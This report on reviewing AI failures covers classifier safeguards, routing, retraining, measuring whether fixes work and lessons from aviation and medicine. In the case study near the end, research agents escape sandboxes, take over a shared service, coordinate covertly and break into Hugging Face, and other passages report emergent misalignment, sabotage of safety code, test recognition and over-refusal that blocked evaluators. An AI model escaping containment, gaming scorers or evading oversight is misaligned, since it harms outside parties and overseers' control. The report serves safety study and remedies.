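Most of the compute saving comes from checking in two stages. A probe, which tests the model's internal activity using very little compute, screens every exchange. It passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier that reads the question and the answer together. Suppose, using invented figures, that the probe flags 5% of a million harmless exchanges and the classifier wrongly confirms 1% of those. The classifier then reads 50,000 exchanges instead of a million, and users get a refusal in 500, or 0.05%.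 The probe can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check.

But harmful exchanges can slip through at either stage. If each stage independently catches 95% of them, both stages catch only about 90%, so the developer has to set the probe to flag generously.

The published refusal and compute figures are low, but they come from models that Anthropic has since superseded. It measured refusals on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and estimated compute for Claude Opus 4.0. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper behind the system, reports a 40-fold reduction in compute, but the comparison is with a more compute-intensive design that Anthropic tried along the way, not with the 2025 version. At ten million harmless queries a day, a 0.05% refusal rate would still mean 5,000 refusals a day, probably concentrated among people such as chemistry teachers.

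The bigger caveat is that the refusal rate depends on where the developer draws the boundary. Anthropic reported that when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, since a session can contain many queries and these safeguards covered more subjects. But Anthropic had also deliberately made the safeguards cover a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

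In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then consulted experts, rewrote the rules to exempt harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In August it reported about 85% fewer biology-related interventions in its tests. The classifier now allows most questions about lab results and symptoms but still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. As a temporary measure, the original block let everyone else use the model for two months, apart from the suspension, while Anthropic built something narrower.

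Tightening a classifier after an incident can increase false positives. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Routing some conversations to another model

A system can send a flagged request to a different model instead of refusing it. At launch, Fable 5 sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Since August, it has sent flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less useful to someone planning harm. OpenAI used routing for a different purpose in 2025, sending sensitive conversations to a model it considered better suited to them.

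Routing flagged requests to a second model is weaker than refusing them because the user still gets an answer, so safety depends on the second model. But a false positive does less damage. A student with a harmless question about viruses gets a slightly worse answer instead of none, so the developer can flag more requests with the same overall inconvenience to users.

The losses are larger for anyone who needs the stronger model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate on one test, ProgramBench, was 100%. Outside evaluators are among the people most likely to find the next failure, so a measure that obstructs them can leave other problems undiscovered.

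Anthropic reduces this burden by exempting some users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model, and that organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. A company in Hugging Face's position would need to apply before the attack.

Routing also raises the question of whether to tell users. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard that limited its use for AI research, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day, after a backlash. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, whereas a hidden one "can be targeted more narrowly" and has very few false positives. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and made the fallback visible.

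Secrecy can make a measure narrower, at least for a while. But a researcher who doesn't know that a safeguard has changed the answer may publish a false result, and users can't report false positives they can't see. The low false-positive rate would also be hard for anyone outside the company to check.

### Retraining, and a line in the system prompt

Targeted retraining changes the model itself. The developer collects situations like the one that led to the failure, writes or rewards better responses, and trains the model further. This can help where no outside barrier is practical, such as when a model flatters people or gives bad advice in ordinary conversation. Although the aim is narrow, every user gets the retrained model, including those whose conversations have nothing to do with the failure.

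A line in the system prompt is the fastest option but also the weakest. OpenAI used one to curb GPT-4o's sycophancy the night before it began withdrawing the update. Such a line applies to every conversation that uses the prompt, and it works only if the model follows it.

Instructing a model to avoid a behavior sometimes works. In Anthropic's replays, a note from the operator was enough to stop Claude Opus 4.7, but reminders to Mythos 5 wore off within a few turns. If an agent's task runs for several hundred turns, an instruction given at the start may have little effect by the end. It is reasonable to use instructions while building a stronger safeguard, but risky to rely on them alone.

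### Does narrow training stay narrow?

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from one narrow bad behaviour to others. By the time *Nature* published the work in January 2026, they had seen rates of up to 50% in some models.

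In the same study, a model trained on examples where the user asked for insecure code for a security class learned to write the same flawed code but hardly misbehaved elsewhere. So the model that misbehaved more widely seems to have learned not only how to write bad code but also something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a user. OpenAI researchers found support for this in June 2025, when they identified a pattern of internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". They could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by strengthening or weakening this pattern.

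Harmless behaviour can spread too. In another experiment, from December 2025, researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and named the telegraph as a major recent invention.

These researchers deliberately introduced a quirk or a fault, whereas a reviewer wants to correct one. Corrections can spread too, sometimes usefully. The OpenAI team found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a model with emergent misalignment.

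Other corrections don't spread far enough. In November 2025 Anthropic described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and had then begun to misbehave in other ways. When researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only chats would have missed the remaining problem.

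More varied safety training worked better, as did inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This fits the security class result, since in both cases the model learned the same act without learning that it was a betrayal.

A correction can also make a model harder to test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, trained two models to follow rules against acting covertly. In one of them, o3, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests, many of them unlike the training examples. But the models also reasoned more often about whether they were being tested, and behaved better when they thought they were, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would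 carry over to real use. The UK replays from October 2026 leave a similar doubt about Claude Opus 5.5, which didn't attack but often suspected it was being tested.

Corrections may fade when the developer trains the model again for other reasons. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that customising a model with ordinary, harmless data could weaken its safety training. Those models are old now, but developers still update their models often, and each update could undo an earlier fix.

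Targeted retraining is still an option given these results, but it is a poor sole defence against a serious failure. It is better used alongside an outside barrier and with training examples from chats, agent tasks and any other setting where the failure could happen.

### Patching one failure at a time

Critics of targeted measures object that failures will keep occurring, so a developer who patches them one at a time will never finish. The patches' side effects also add up. If each patch wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, 100 patches could refuse about 5%, assuming their mistakes don't overlap. If each adds 1% to computing costs, 100 would double the bill, though some could share computations. The developer would have built a broad restriction without deciding to, and nobody would have weighed the total wrongful refusals and expense against the benefit.

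A narrow measure should address the class of conditions that produced the failure, not just the instance. Blocking the State Department's website would have prevented the visa applications by Anthropic's model, but not the false tip to the Philadelphia police. In both cases, a model was doing an exercise and could submit a form on the live internet. Preventing models from submitting live forms during any exercise would have stopped both, with little inconvenience to anyone except staff who need an exception.

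IHI's examples of strong actions include medical tubing with connectors that fit only the correct device. A hospital that buys this tubing prevents the mix-up that prompted the review, as well as others that nobody there has made yet.

Software engineers have done this on a much larger scale. For years, most of the serious security flaws in Google's Android system came from mistakes in how programs handle memory, and engineers fixed them one by one. Google then began writing new code in programming languages that prevent most such mistakes. It reported in 2024 that memory mistakes had fallen from 76% to 24% of Android's security flaws in about five years, even though much of the old code remained.

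To choose the class, reviewers can start with the contributing factors and remove incidental details, such as the website's address or the model's name. They can then widen the measure one step at a time. For the visa forms, the steps might be the State Department's site, all government sites, all live forms, and all internet access. Each step prevents more failures but obstructs more legitimate work. Blocking all internet access would rule out any test that needs it, so live forms look like the right place to stop. Reviewers can then check whether the measure would have prevented an earlier incident or near miss that looked different. If not, it may still cover only one instance.

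The objection is harder to answer when people are looking for ways around a safeguard. Anthropic expects users to keep finding bypasses and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. It and other companies are drafting a way to score each bypass by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A developer could then leave the trivial bypasses alone and focus on the rest, which would save effort and inconvenience users less.

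The bypass that Amazon reported would probably have scored low on the first criterion. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, so the new classifier may have done more to get the export controls lifted than to prevent attacks. The classifier also inconvenienced programmers with harmless requests.

Quick patches are still reasonable in the first days after a failure, when the class of failure isn't yet clear. But the developer should record which contributing factors each patch addresses. If a third patch addresses the same factors as the first two, the developer should reopen the review and look for the condition they share.

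## Checking whether the measure worked

Waiting to see whether a failure happens again works as a test of a safety measure when the failure is common. But a rare failure may, by chance, not happen again for a long time even if the measure does nothing.

### What a quiet year proves

Suppose a failure happens twice a year on average, at random times. Divide the year into n short intervals, each with a 2/n chance of containing a failure. The probability of a year without a failure is then (1 − 2/n)ⁿ, which approaches e⁻², or about 0.135, as the intervals get shorter. So a developer who adopts a useless measure still has about a 14% chance of seeing no failures for a year.

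| Time without a failure | Probability if the measure did nothing | Probability if it halved the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37% | 61% |
| 1 year | 14% | 37% |
| 18 months | 5% | 22% |
| 3 years | 0.2% | 5% |

Luck becomes an unlikely explanation only after about 18 months without a failure, when the developer would otherwise have expected three (the rule of three again). Few models stay in service that long. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and introduced Fable 5.2 before the end of the year.

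The probability that the measure is useless also depends on how promising it looked beforehand, so it is not the same as the 14%. If reviewers thought the measure equally likely to work perfectly or do nothing, a quiet year lowers the chance that it does nothing from 50% to about 12%. If they started at 80%, as they might for a reminder to staff, the same quiet year lowers it only to 35%.

Comparing failure counts from before and after a measure can mislead if use of the system also changed. Suppose there were four failures in the year before and one in the year after. If the measure did nothing and use stayed the same, each of the five failures was equally likely to happen in either year, and there is a 19% chance that no more than one would happen in the second. But if people used the system twice as much in the second year, each failure was twice as likely to happen then, and the chance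 drops to 4.5%. For a fast-growing AI service, the same counts could be weak or fairly good evidence that the measure worked, depending on how much use grew.

### Regression to the mean

Developers tend to act when failures are at their worst, and an unusually bad period is usually followed by a more ordinary one (regression to the mean).

If a supplier has 100 business customers that each have two incidents a year on average, about five of them will have five or more in a given year by chance alone. Suppose the supplier gives those five a new safety setting, and the next year they average two incidents each. That is a fall of more than 60%, but it would have happened without the setting.

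The supplier could avoid this mistake by comparing those customers with others that had an equally bad year but didn't get the setting. If there are none, it can use a baseline of several years, so that one bad year counts for less.

### Evidence that arrives sooner

Near misses happen more often than incidents, so a change in their rate shows up faster. Suppose that, across all the supplier's customers, the calendar agent from the imaginary clinic loses appointments this way twice a year. It selects the wrong bookings 200 times a year, but something usually stops it. The supplier then retrains the agent, and wrong selections fall from 50 in one quarter to 25 in the next. Chance alone would produce a fall that large less than once in 200 tries.

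The right count depends on the measure. If the supplier adds a confirmation step instead, the agent will select the wrong bookings as often as before, but staff will catch more of them. Reported near misses may even rise, because staff will catch some errors that would previously have become incidents.

Someone also has to collect near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries do this systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

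Developers can also test the measure directly. A replay, which reviewers use to look for causes, can show whether the remedy changes the outcome. For the clinic, the supplier could build a set of tests like this:

1. Run the original situation on the old system and confirm that it fails. If the old system passes, the test can't show that the measure helped.
2. Run it many times on the new system.
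3. Change the incidental details. The clinic might become a dental practice, "test" might become "trial", and the request might come halfway through a long task.
4. Add harmless requests that look similar, such as deleting a real batch of dummy entries, to find out how often the measure gets in the way.
5. Have someone outside the engineering team write some of the variants and keep them back until the measure is finished, so that nobody can tune it to pass them.

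Testing variants matters a great deal. Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 worked much better when they were the last thing the model read than when they came a few turns earlier, so anyone who tested them only at the end would have thought they were a decent fix.

For milder and more common failures, a developer can give the measure to a random half of its users first. Both halves then use the same model in the same week, so any difference in failure rates comes from the measure or from chance. Withholding protection against severe harm this way would be hard to justify. But if the developer has to introduce a measure gradually anyway, it can choose at random who gets it first.

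### Aviation's falling death rate

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. Government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to pursue it. AeroSafety World (2007) describes how the team chose its measures, in an article by Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part:

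1. CAST collected the accidents from 1987 to 1996 that had killed someone or destroyed an aircraft, and assigned each to one type. It began with the three deadliest: flying a working aircraft into the ground, accidents during approach and landing, and loss of control in flight.
2. For each type, specialists worked through detailed accident reports, listed everything that had gone wrong and proposed remedies. The specialists on collisions with the ground studied 10 reports and proposed 106 measures, each with a score for its likely effectiveness.
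3. A second team asked whether each measure was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, quick enough, achievable without lengthy regulation and acceptable to the public. It combined the best ones into a short list of projects.
4. A permanent group of analysts weighted each past accident by its severity and estimated how much of that risk each project would have removed. CAST approved projects that promised a good return for their cost.

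By October 2007 CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects, and the analysts estimated that its work had cut the risk of fatal accidents by 73%. But the estimate came from the same kind of calculation CAST had used to choose the projects, so it isn't independent evidence that the projects worked.

According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits the work of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

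It's hard to say how much of the fall CAST caused. Flying has become about twice as safe every decade since the late 1960s, according to a finding by the statistician Arnold Barnett reported in MIT News. At that pace, the risk would have halved between 1998 and 2008 anyway. Instead it fell by 83%, to about a third of the level expected from the trend alone. We can't credit CAST with all of that difference, because it started after a run of bad years and some improvement was likely without it. The comparison is also rough, because the two figures use different measures of risk and CAST may have contributed to the later part of the trend.

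The accident counts are also small. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents in 23 years, or fewer than three a year.

The case is stronger for some individual measures. Cockpit systems that warn pilots when they are flying too close to the ground helped to almost eliminate that type of accident on American airliners. A general improvement in flying is a weaker explanation for this drop because these are the accidents the systems are designed to prevent. CAST also checked for side effects. Airlines' data showed that the systems sometimes gave warnings when there was no danger, and that pilots were becoming desensitised to them. After CAST made two changes, pilots reported fewer false alarms, according to the FAA.

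In aviation, too, a danger grew while the safety record was good. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. American airlines had gone almost 16 years without a major crash. FlightGlobal reports that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near that airport 15,214 times over the previous three years or so, or about 13 times a day. Most of these encounters weren't alarming, but in 85 the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA could have looked at the data at any time, but the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the agency had neither analysed it sufficiently nor acted in time.

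### Anaesthesia's disputed success

In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to study insurers' files on closed malpractice claims, because no single hospital had enough disasters to learn from. For one resulting paper, *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, reviewers judged that extra monitors could have prevented the injury in almost a third of cases. The most useful combination was a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnometer, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. The preventable cases were also the worst, and cost insurers 11 times as much as the others.

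These judgements are shaky because the reviewers knew how each case had ended. In a related study, reviewers agreed poorly on whether a monitor would have prevented a particular complication, according to the APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted monitoring standards in 1985. The American Society of Anesthesiologists issued national standards in 1986 and required pulse oximetry from 1990. Insurers encouraged monitoring with discounts and restrictive policies. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine reported that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from about two in 10,000 in the early 1980s to one in 200,000 or 300,000. In 2002 the anaesthesiologist Robert Lagasse disputed this. He found a rate of about one in 13,000 at two hospitals and argued that much of the apparent fall occurred because researchers had changed which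 deaths they attributed to anaesthesia.

There is little direct evidence that the monitors saved lives. An American evidence review, *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, found only two studies that met its criteria. One compared serious accidents among healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals before and after the standards were introduced. There were ten in 757,000 anaesthetics before and one in 244,000 afterwards. If the standards had done nothing, a result at least this good would still have happened about one time in five.

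The other study was a randomised trial of pulse oximetry in about 20,800 patients. Staff with oximeters detected far more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients had about as many complications and deaths as patients in the other group. The devices may still be useful. If anaesthesia kills one patient in 10,000, each half of the trial would have had about one such death, so even a perfect monitor could hardly have made a visible difference to the number of deaths.

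The improvement has other possible explanations. In the APSF's *ASA Panel Examines Improved Anesthesia Mortality/Morbidity*, an insurance representative says that claims of all types became rarer and less severe, not only those involving a lack of oxygen. This is some evidence against the monitors being the main cause, since they mostly detect problems with oxygen and breathing. LSU Law's *The End of the Crisis* partly credits high insurance premiums, which drove many marginal practitioners out of anaesthesia and pushed the profession to set basic standards, such as having someone stay with the patient. In 2006, researchers using the closed claims found that the share involving death or brain damage had been falling steadily since 1975, and that the decline seemed unrelated to the spread of the monitors.

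Anaesthetists adopted the monitors anyway. That was probably the right decision, because the devices are cheap and detect a danger that staff can often correct within minutes. For very rare harms, a plausible mechanism and a low cost may be the best grounds available for adopting a measure.

### Models that recognise the test

AI developers can run far more tests than a hospital can, but a model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 recognised almost every standard test as a test, and GPT-6 Astra often recognised that the UK AI Security Institute's simulation was not real.

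A useless fix can look successful if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises half of the tests and always behaves well in those, but fails in 10% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 5%. The developer then trains it on situations like the incident, but the only effect is that the model now recognises 90% of the tests. The measured rate falls to 1%, while the rate in real use is still 10%.

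Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real use, as OpenAI did with past conversations. They can also calculate a separate failure rate for runs in which the model doesn't say it suspects a test, although a model can suspect one without saying so. In 2025, Anthropic tried suppressing the internal activity that is associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

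A measure that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation is easier to check. An engineer can test a network block with an ordinary script that tries to connect to the internet, which avoids the problem that a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

Tests also leak into training data. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new school maths problems to match a popular public test. Several families of models did consistently worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, though the leading models scored nearly the same on both. Tests based on incidents are especially exposed because a good public report describes the situation in detail and may end up in later models' training data. A developer can put a unique string of characters in its test files so that others can filter them out, but a news article about the incident won't contain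 the string. Keeping some variants of the test private and writing new ones regularly is safer.

A new version of the model can also undo a fix, much as the GPT-4o update weakened an existing check on sycophancy. The developer needs to repeat the incident tests for every release and whenever it changes the system prompt or the agent's tools. If the model passes only because an outside barrier blocks the failure, the developer should record that, or someone may later remove the barrier, thinking the model no longer needs it.

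### When to remove a measure

An absence of recorded failures doesn't show whether a safety measure is still necessary, because the measure may be preventing them. American regulators faced this problem with clozapine, the only drug approved for schizophrenia that other drugs haven't controlled.

Clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, a sharp drop in a type of white blood cell that can lead to fatal infections. Of 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, before monitoring was widespread, 35% were fatal. When the FDA approved the drug in 1989, it required weekly blood tests, and pharmacies could not dispense the next supply without a result. By 1997, about 3% of 585 cases had been fatal. Better treatment of infections may explain some of that fall.

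The FDA then loosened the rules as evidence accumulated, according to its *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024). In 1998 it allowed testing to drop to every two weeks after the first six months of treatment, but rejected its advisers' recommendation to make tests optional after a year. In 2005 it allowed testing every four weeks after the first year. In 2015 it lowered the blood counts at which doctors had to interrupt treatment, and let some patients restart the drug after severe neutropenia.

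The same year, the FDA merged six manufacturers' monitoring programmes into one. The new website had technical faults, callers waited a long time for help, and some patients couldn't get their medicine. The agency stopped enforcing many of the requirements, which created an accidental experiment. Insurance records suggest that new patients had two or three tests a month in the first six months, instead of four, and that about a fifth of courses of treatment included no tests. The FDA's studies nevertheless found very few deaths. The experiment was imperfect because the records miss some tests and most doctors still did some testing.

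Meanwhile the programme was keeping some patients from treatment. In a survey of prescribers, 60% reported frequent delays because of the required blood tests, though about two-thirds thought the tests' benefits outweighed their drawbacks. An erratum from the FDA (2024) states that exceptions to the rules had given 64,208 patients access to the drug. This statement replaced an estimate in the FDA's briefing that full enforcement could delay or stop treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year.

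To decide what to do, the agency asked whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and how consistently they tested patients. It concluded that the risk was much the same, and that doctors knew about it and mostly tested for it, though less often than they should. Its advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the requirement to document and verify blood results, PsychiatryOnline reports. The programme ended on 13 June 2025, but the FDA (2025) still recommends the blood tests, and the boxed warning remains on the label.

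Other evidence supports concentrating the tests early in treatment. *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, a statement by European experts, reports that 84% of severe cases occur in the first 18 weeks. In *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan*, the rate of the most severe form of neutropenia was about 70 times lower by the third year than in the first. The European statement also reports that severe neutropenia was equally common in studies from before and after monitoring began. Monitoring may still have saved lives, because a test can lead a doctor to act before an infection becomes fatal.

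An AI developer can ask much the same questions as the FDA: whether the failure is still possible, whether another safeguard now covers it, and whether people would take the precaution without being forced to. It can also switch the measure off in a sealed environment and run the incident tests, which the FDA could not do. If the model passes, the developer can remove the measure for a small random group of users, monitor near misses, and extend the removal to more users if nothing gets worse. It should decide beforehand which results would lead it to restore the measure.

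### Could these methods become a ritual?

Some people in AI safety doubt that much of what works in aviation and medicine will transfer to AI. They argue that those fields deal with stable systems that specialists understand well, so a checklist can list the right things, whereas nobody understands AI models that well and the models change every few months. They expect companies that import expensive, ill-fitting procedures to end up following them as a formality, and staff to learn that skipping a step has no consequences. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this normalisation of deviance in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. NASA had seen damage to the space shuttle's rocket seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable.

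The objection is partly right, and it applies most strongly to practices that rely on a long statistical record. CAST needed ten years of comparable accidents, and the nuclear industry's precursor scores need even more data. If an AI developer calculated such scores without that data, the results would not be meaningful.

Checklists and staff training also transfer poorly to questions such as whether a model has good intentions, but they are still useful for ordinary engineering. Someone can check that a test environment has no internet connection without understanding the model, and that check would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's break-ins.

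Confidential reporting is useful when people have seen something go wrong but have a reason to keep quiet, and AI companies have many such people. It doesn't require a stable system, and it may be even more valuable when nobody knows which failures to expect.

Barriers and temporary holds can also work when the cause of a failure isn't fully understood. Doctors still don't fully understand how clozapine destroys white blood cells, but they can see the count falling and stop the drug. Likewise, removing an agent's permission to send money prevents transfers regardless of why the agent tried to make them, unless a new model finds another route.

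Replays and incident tests suit AI better than they suit aviation, although test awareness may erode that advantage as models improve.

Safety work can become a formality in established industries too. Hospitals complete nearly all of their weak corrective actions, and the FAA had thousands of records of close encounters over Washington. A developer can guard against this by deciding in advance which test results would block a release. If twenty releases in a row pass the incident tests, the developer should run the tests on an old model that is known to fail them, to check that they still detect the failure.

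## One case from first warning to final measures

On 5 and 6 July 2026, OpenAI repaired an internal service that its AI agents had been misusing. Five days later, agents that had found another way through the same service broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then investigated for more than a month and changed much of how it trains and tests its models, so the case lets us compare a quick repair with a full review.

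### From May to July

The agents were working on training exercises and on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack software. OpenAI intended most of them to work alone, in sandboxes without internet access. They needed to install software, so the company gave them a shared service that supplied it and could reach the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on 26 August.

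| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent that can't find a file leaves a note in the software service, asking other agents for it. Others add notes, which grow into an improvised message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym agents but let the run continue |
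| 4 July | Heavy use by the agents crashes the service |
| 5–6 July | Staff discover that agents had taken control of the service. They rebuild it and block the known weak points |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A second security alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
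| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and then tells the public |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the break-in a day after the alert and told the public a day later. But it had taken eight days to notice the break-in, and Hugging Face had found it first. On 17 July, OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A stricter reporting deadline would have made almost no difference, because most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the break-in.

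Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An attacker with those credentials might be able to interfere with the alerts meant to expose the attack.

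It is harder to say how rare the failure was, because that depends on what counts as one failure. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack. The attack could be counted as one incident or as about 700, but the agents influenced one another too much to be treated as 700 independent failures.

### Two warnings that went nowhere

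The team that noticed the messages in late May did not convey their significance to the people who later needed to know. When the service crashed in July, the incident response leaders did not understand that agents had been using it to cooperate. Hospitals have the same problem when staff see something odd but don't recognise it as reportable.

The decision on 27 June is harder to judge fairly. The on-call staff knew that agents were using the service as a message board and a way to move around the network. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so staff could expect some probing, and nobody outside the company had been harmed. The strength of the warning also depends on how often similar alerts had been false alarms.

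Still, staff could have asked which safeguards were left, as nuclear regulators do after a near miss. The agents had already got around the separation between runs, and OpenAI's monitors for models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests. That left the network restrictions, and the agents were already misusing a service that had a path through them. They had taken control of that service the day before, although staff didn't find this out until 5 July.

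### Why the first repair failed

The July repair closed the known route. About twelve hours after the rebuilt service came online, three attempts to reach outside websites through it failed. Someone who checked the repair by trying to reproduce the original failure might well have approved it. Less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached outside websites by a different route.

Much of what caused the first failure was still in place. Agents could reach the shared service, and the service could reach the internet. ExploitGym still contained tasks that no model had solved, so agents had a reason to look for a way around them. The main model involved, an unreleased research model, had also been trained while the first message board was available, and rebuilding the service erased the messages without changing what the model had learned.

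This repair would have ranked fairly high on the hospitals' action hierarchy because it changed the equipment instead of reminding people to be careful. But it addressed too narrow a problem, and the events of 8 July were a recurrence even though the technical details differed.

OpenAI could have kept the hacking tests on hold until someone had read what the agents had been writing to one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from ExploitGym runs that began after the restart, so a hold on that one test would probably have prevented the break-in. This is easier to recommend in hindsight, but staff already knew on 6 July that agents had taken over a shared service and given themselves a lasting way back in. The drawback of waiting was a delay in measuring some models' hacking skills, which seems minor.

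Part of the difficulty was classifying the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first saw it mainly as a security issue, even after the break-in. It later concluded that the models had been resorting to unacceptable strategies to complete hard tasks. A security team will close a hole it finds, but someone else has to investigate why the agents were looking for one.

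### What OpenAI found

Broken tasks were a large part of the answer. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. Some of the 198 may just be very hard, but others may have no solution, because the people who built the test couldn't always tell whether a task was possible.

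OpenAI had also given some agents far more computing effort than its customers can buy, to see how much its models could do. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the message board and join in. This makes the 93% a little harder to interpret, since agents with unsolved tasks had more reason to keep working and rarely gave up.

Training had rewarded some of the same conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, as had serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents. OpenAI thinks the communication began as a side effect of deliberately teaching models to work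 in teams.

Agents also adopted goals from one another. One agent paused because it reasoned that it shouldn't do real harm to an outside company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The model still had a sense of what was acceptable, but a message from an unfamiliar agent sometimes overrode it.

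OpenAI's existing safeguards might have caught all this if it had used them. Its monitors already covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. The company had also left out the instructions and controls that surround its public products. In a test it built afterwards, adding ChatGPT's standard software and system prompt could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold, a surprisingly large effect for such a small change. But the effect of instructions can fade, as it did with Mythos 5, so it would be unwise to rely on them alone in runs this long. OpenAI also can't use all of its public safeguards in a hacking test, because some would block the test.

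### What the agents were after

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour independently. Their account of the motive differs from OpenAI's technical report, which describes agents trying to find solutions online. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct-looking answer to any task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers they hadn't reached legitimately. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

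The best remedy depends on why the agents cheated. If they wanted the answers, blocking access to them would help. If they were trying to get past a check that didn't exist, an accurate description of the scoring would have removed that motive, though it would also have shown them that cheating would work. Giving them an acceptable way to report an impossible task would help in either case.

Anthropic's replays offer some support for this, since a model with permission to give up did so every time. OpenAI's investigators couldn't easily run the same experiment on the main model in this case, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. That was a sensible precaution, but it left the review without one of the best ways to test a cause.

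### The response, from narrow to broad

OpenAI's measures ranged from withdrawing one test to pausing a whole stage of training:

| Measure | What it covers | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw ExploitGym | One test | Unsolved tasks, but only in that test |
| Lock away the research model | One model and its close relatives | Habits from training, but only in those models |
| Require a pause if staff can't dismiss an alert within 30 minutes | Runs that trigger the most severe alerts | Warnings that nobody acts on |
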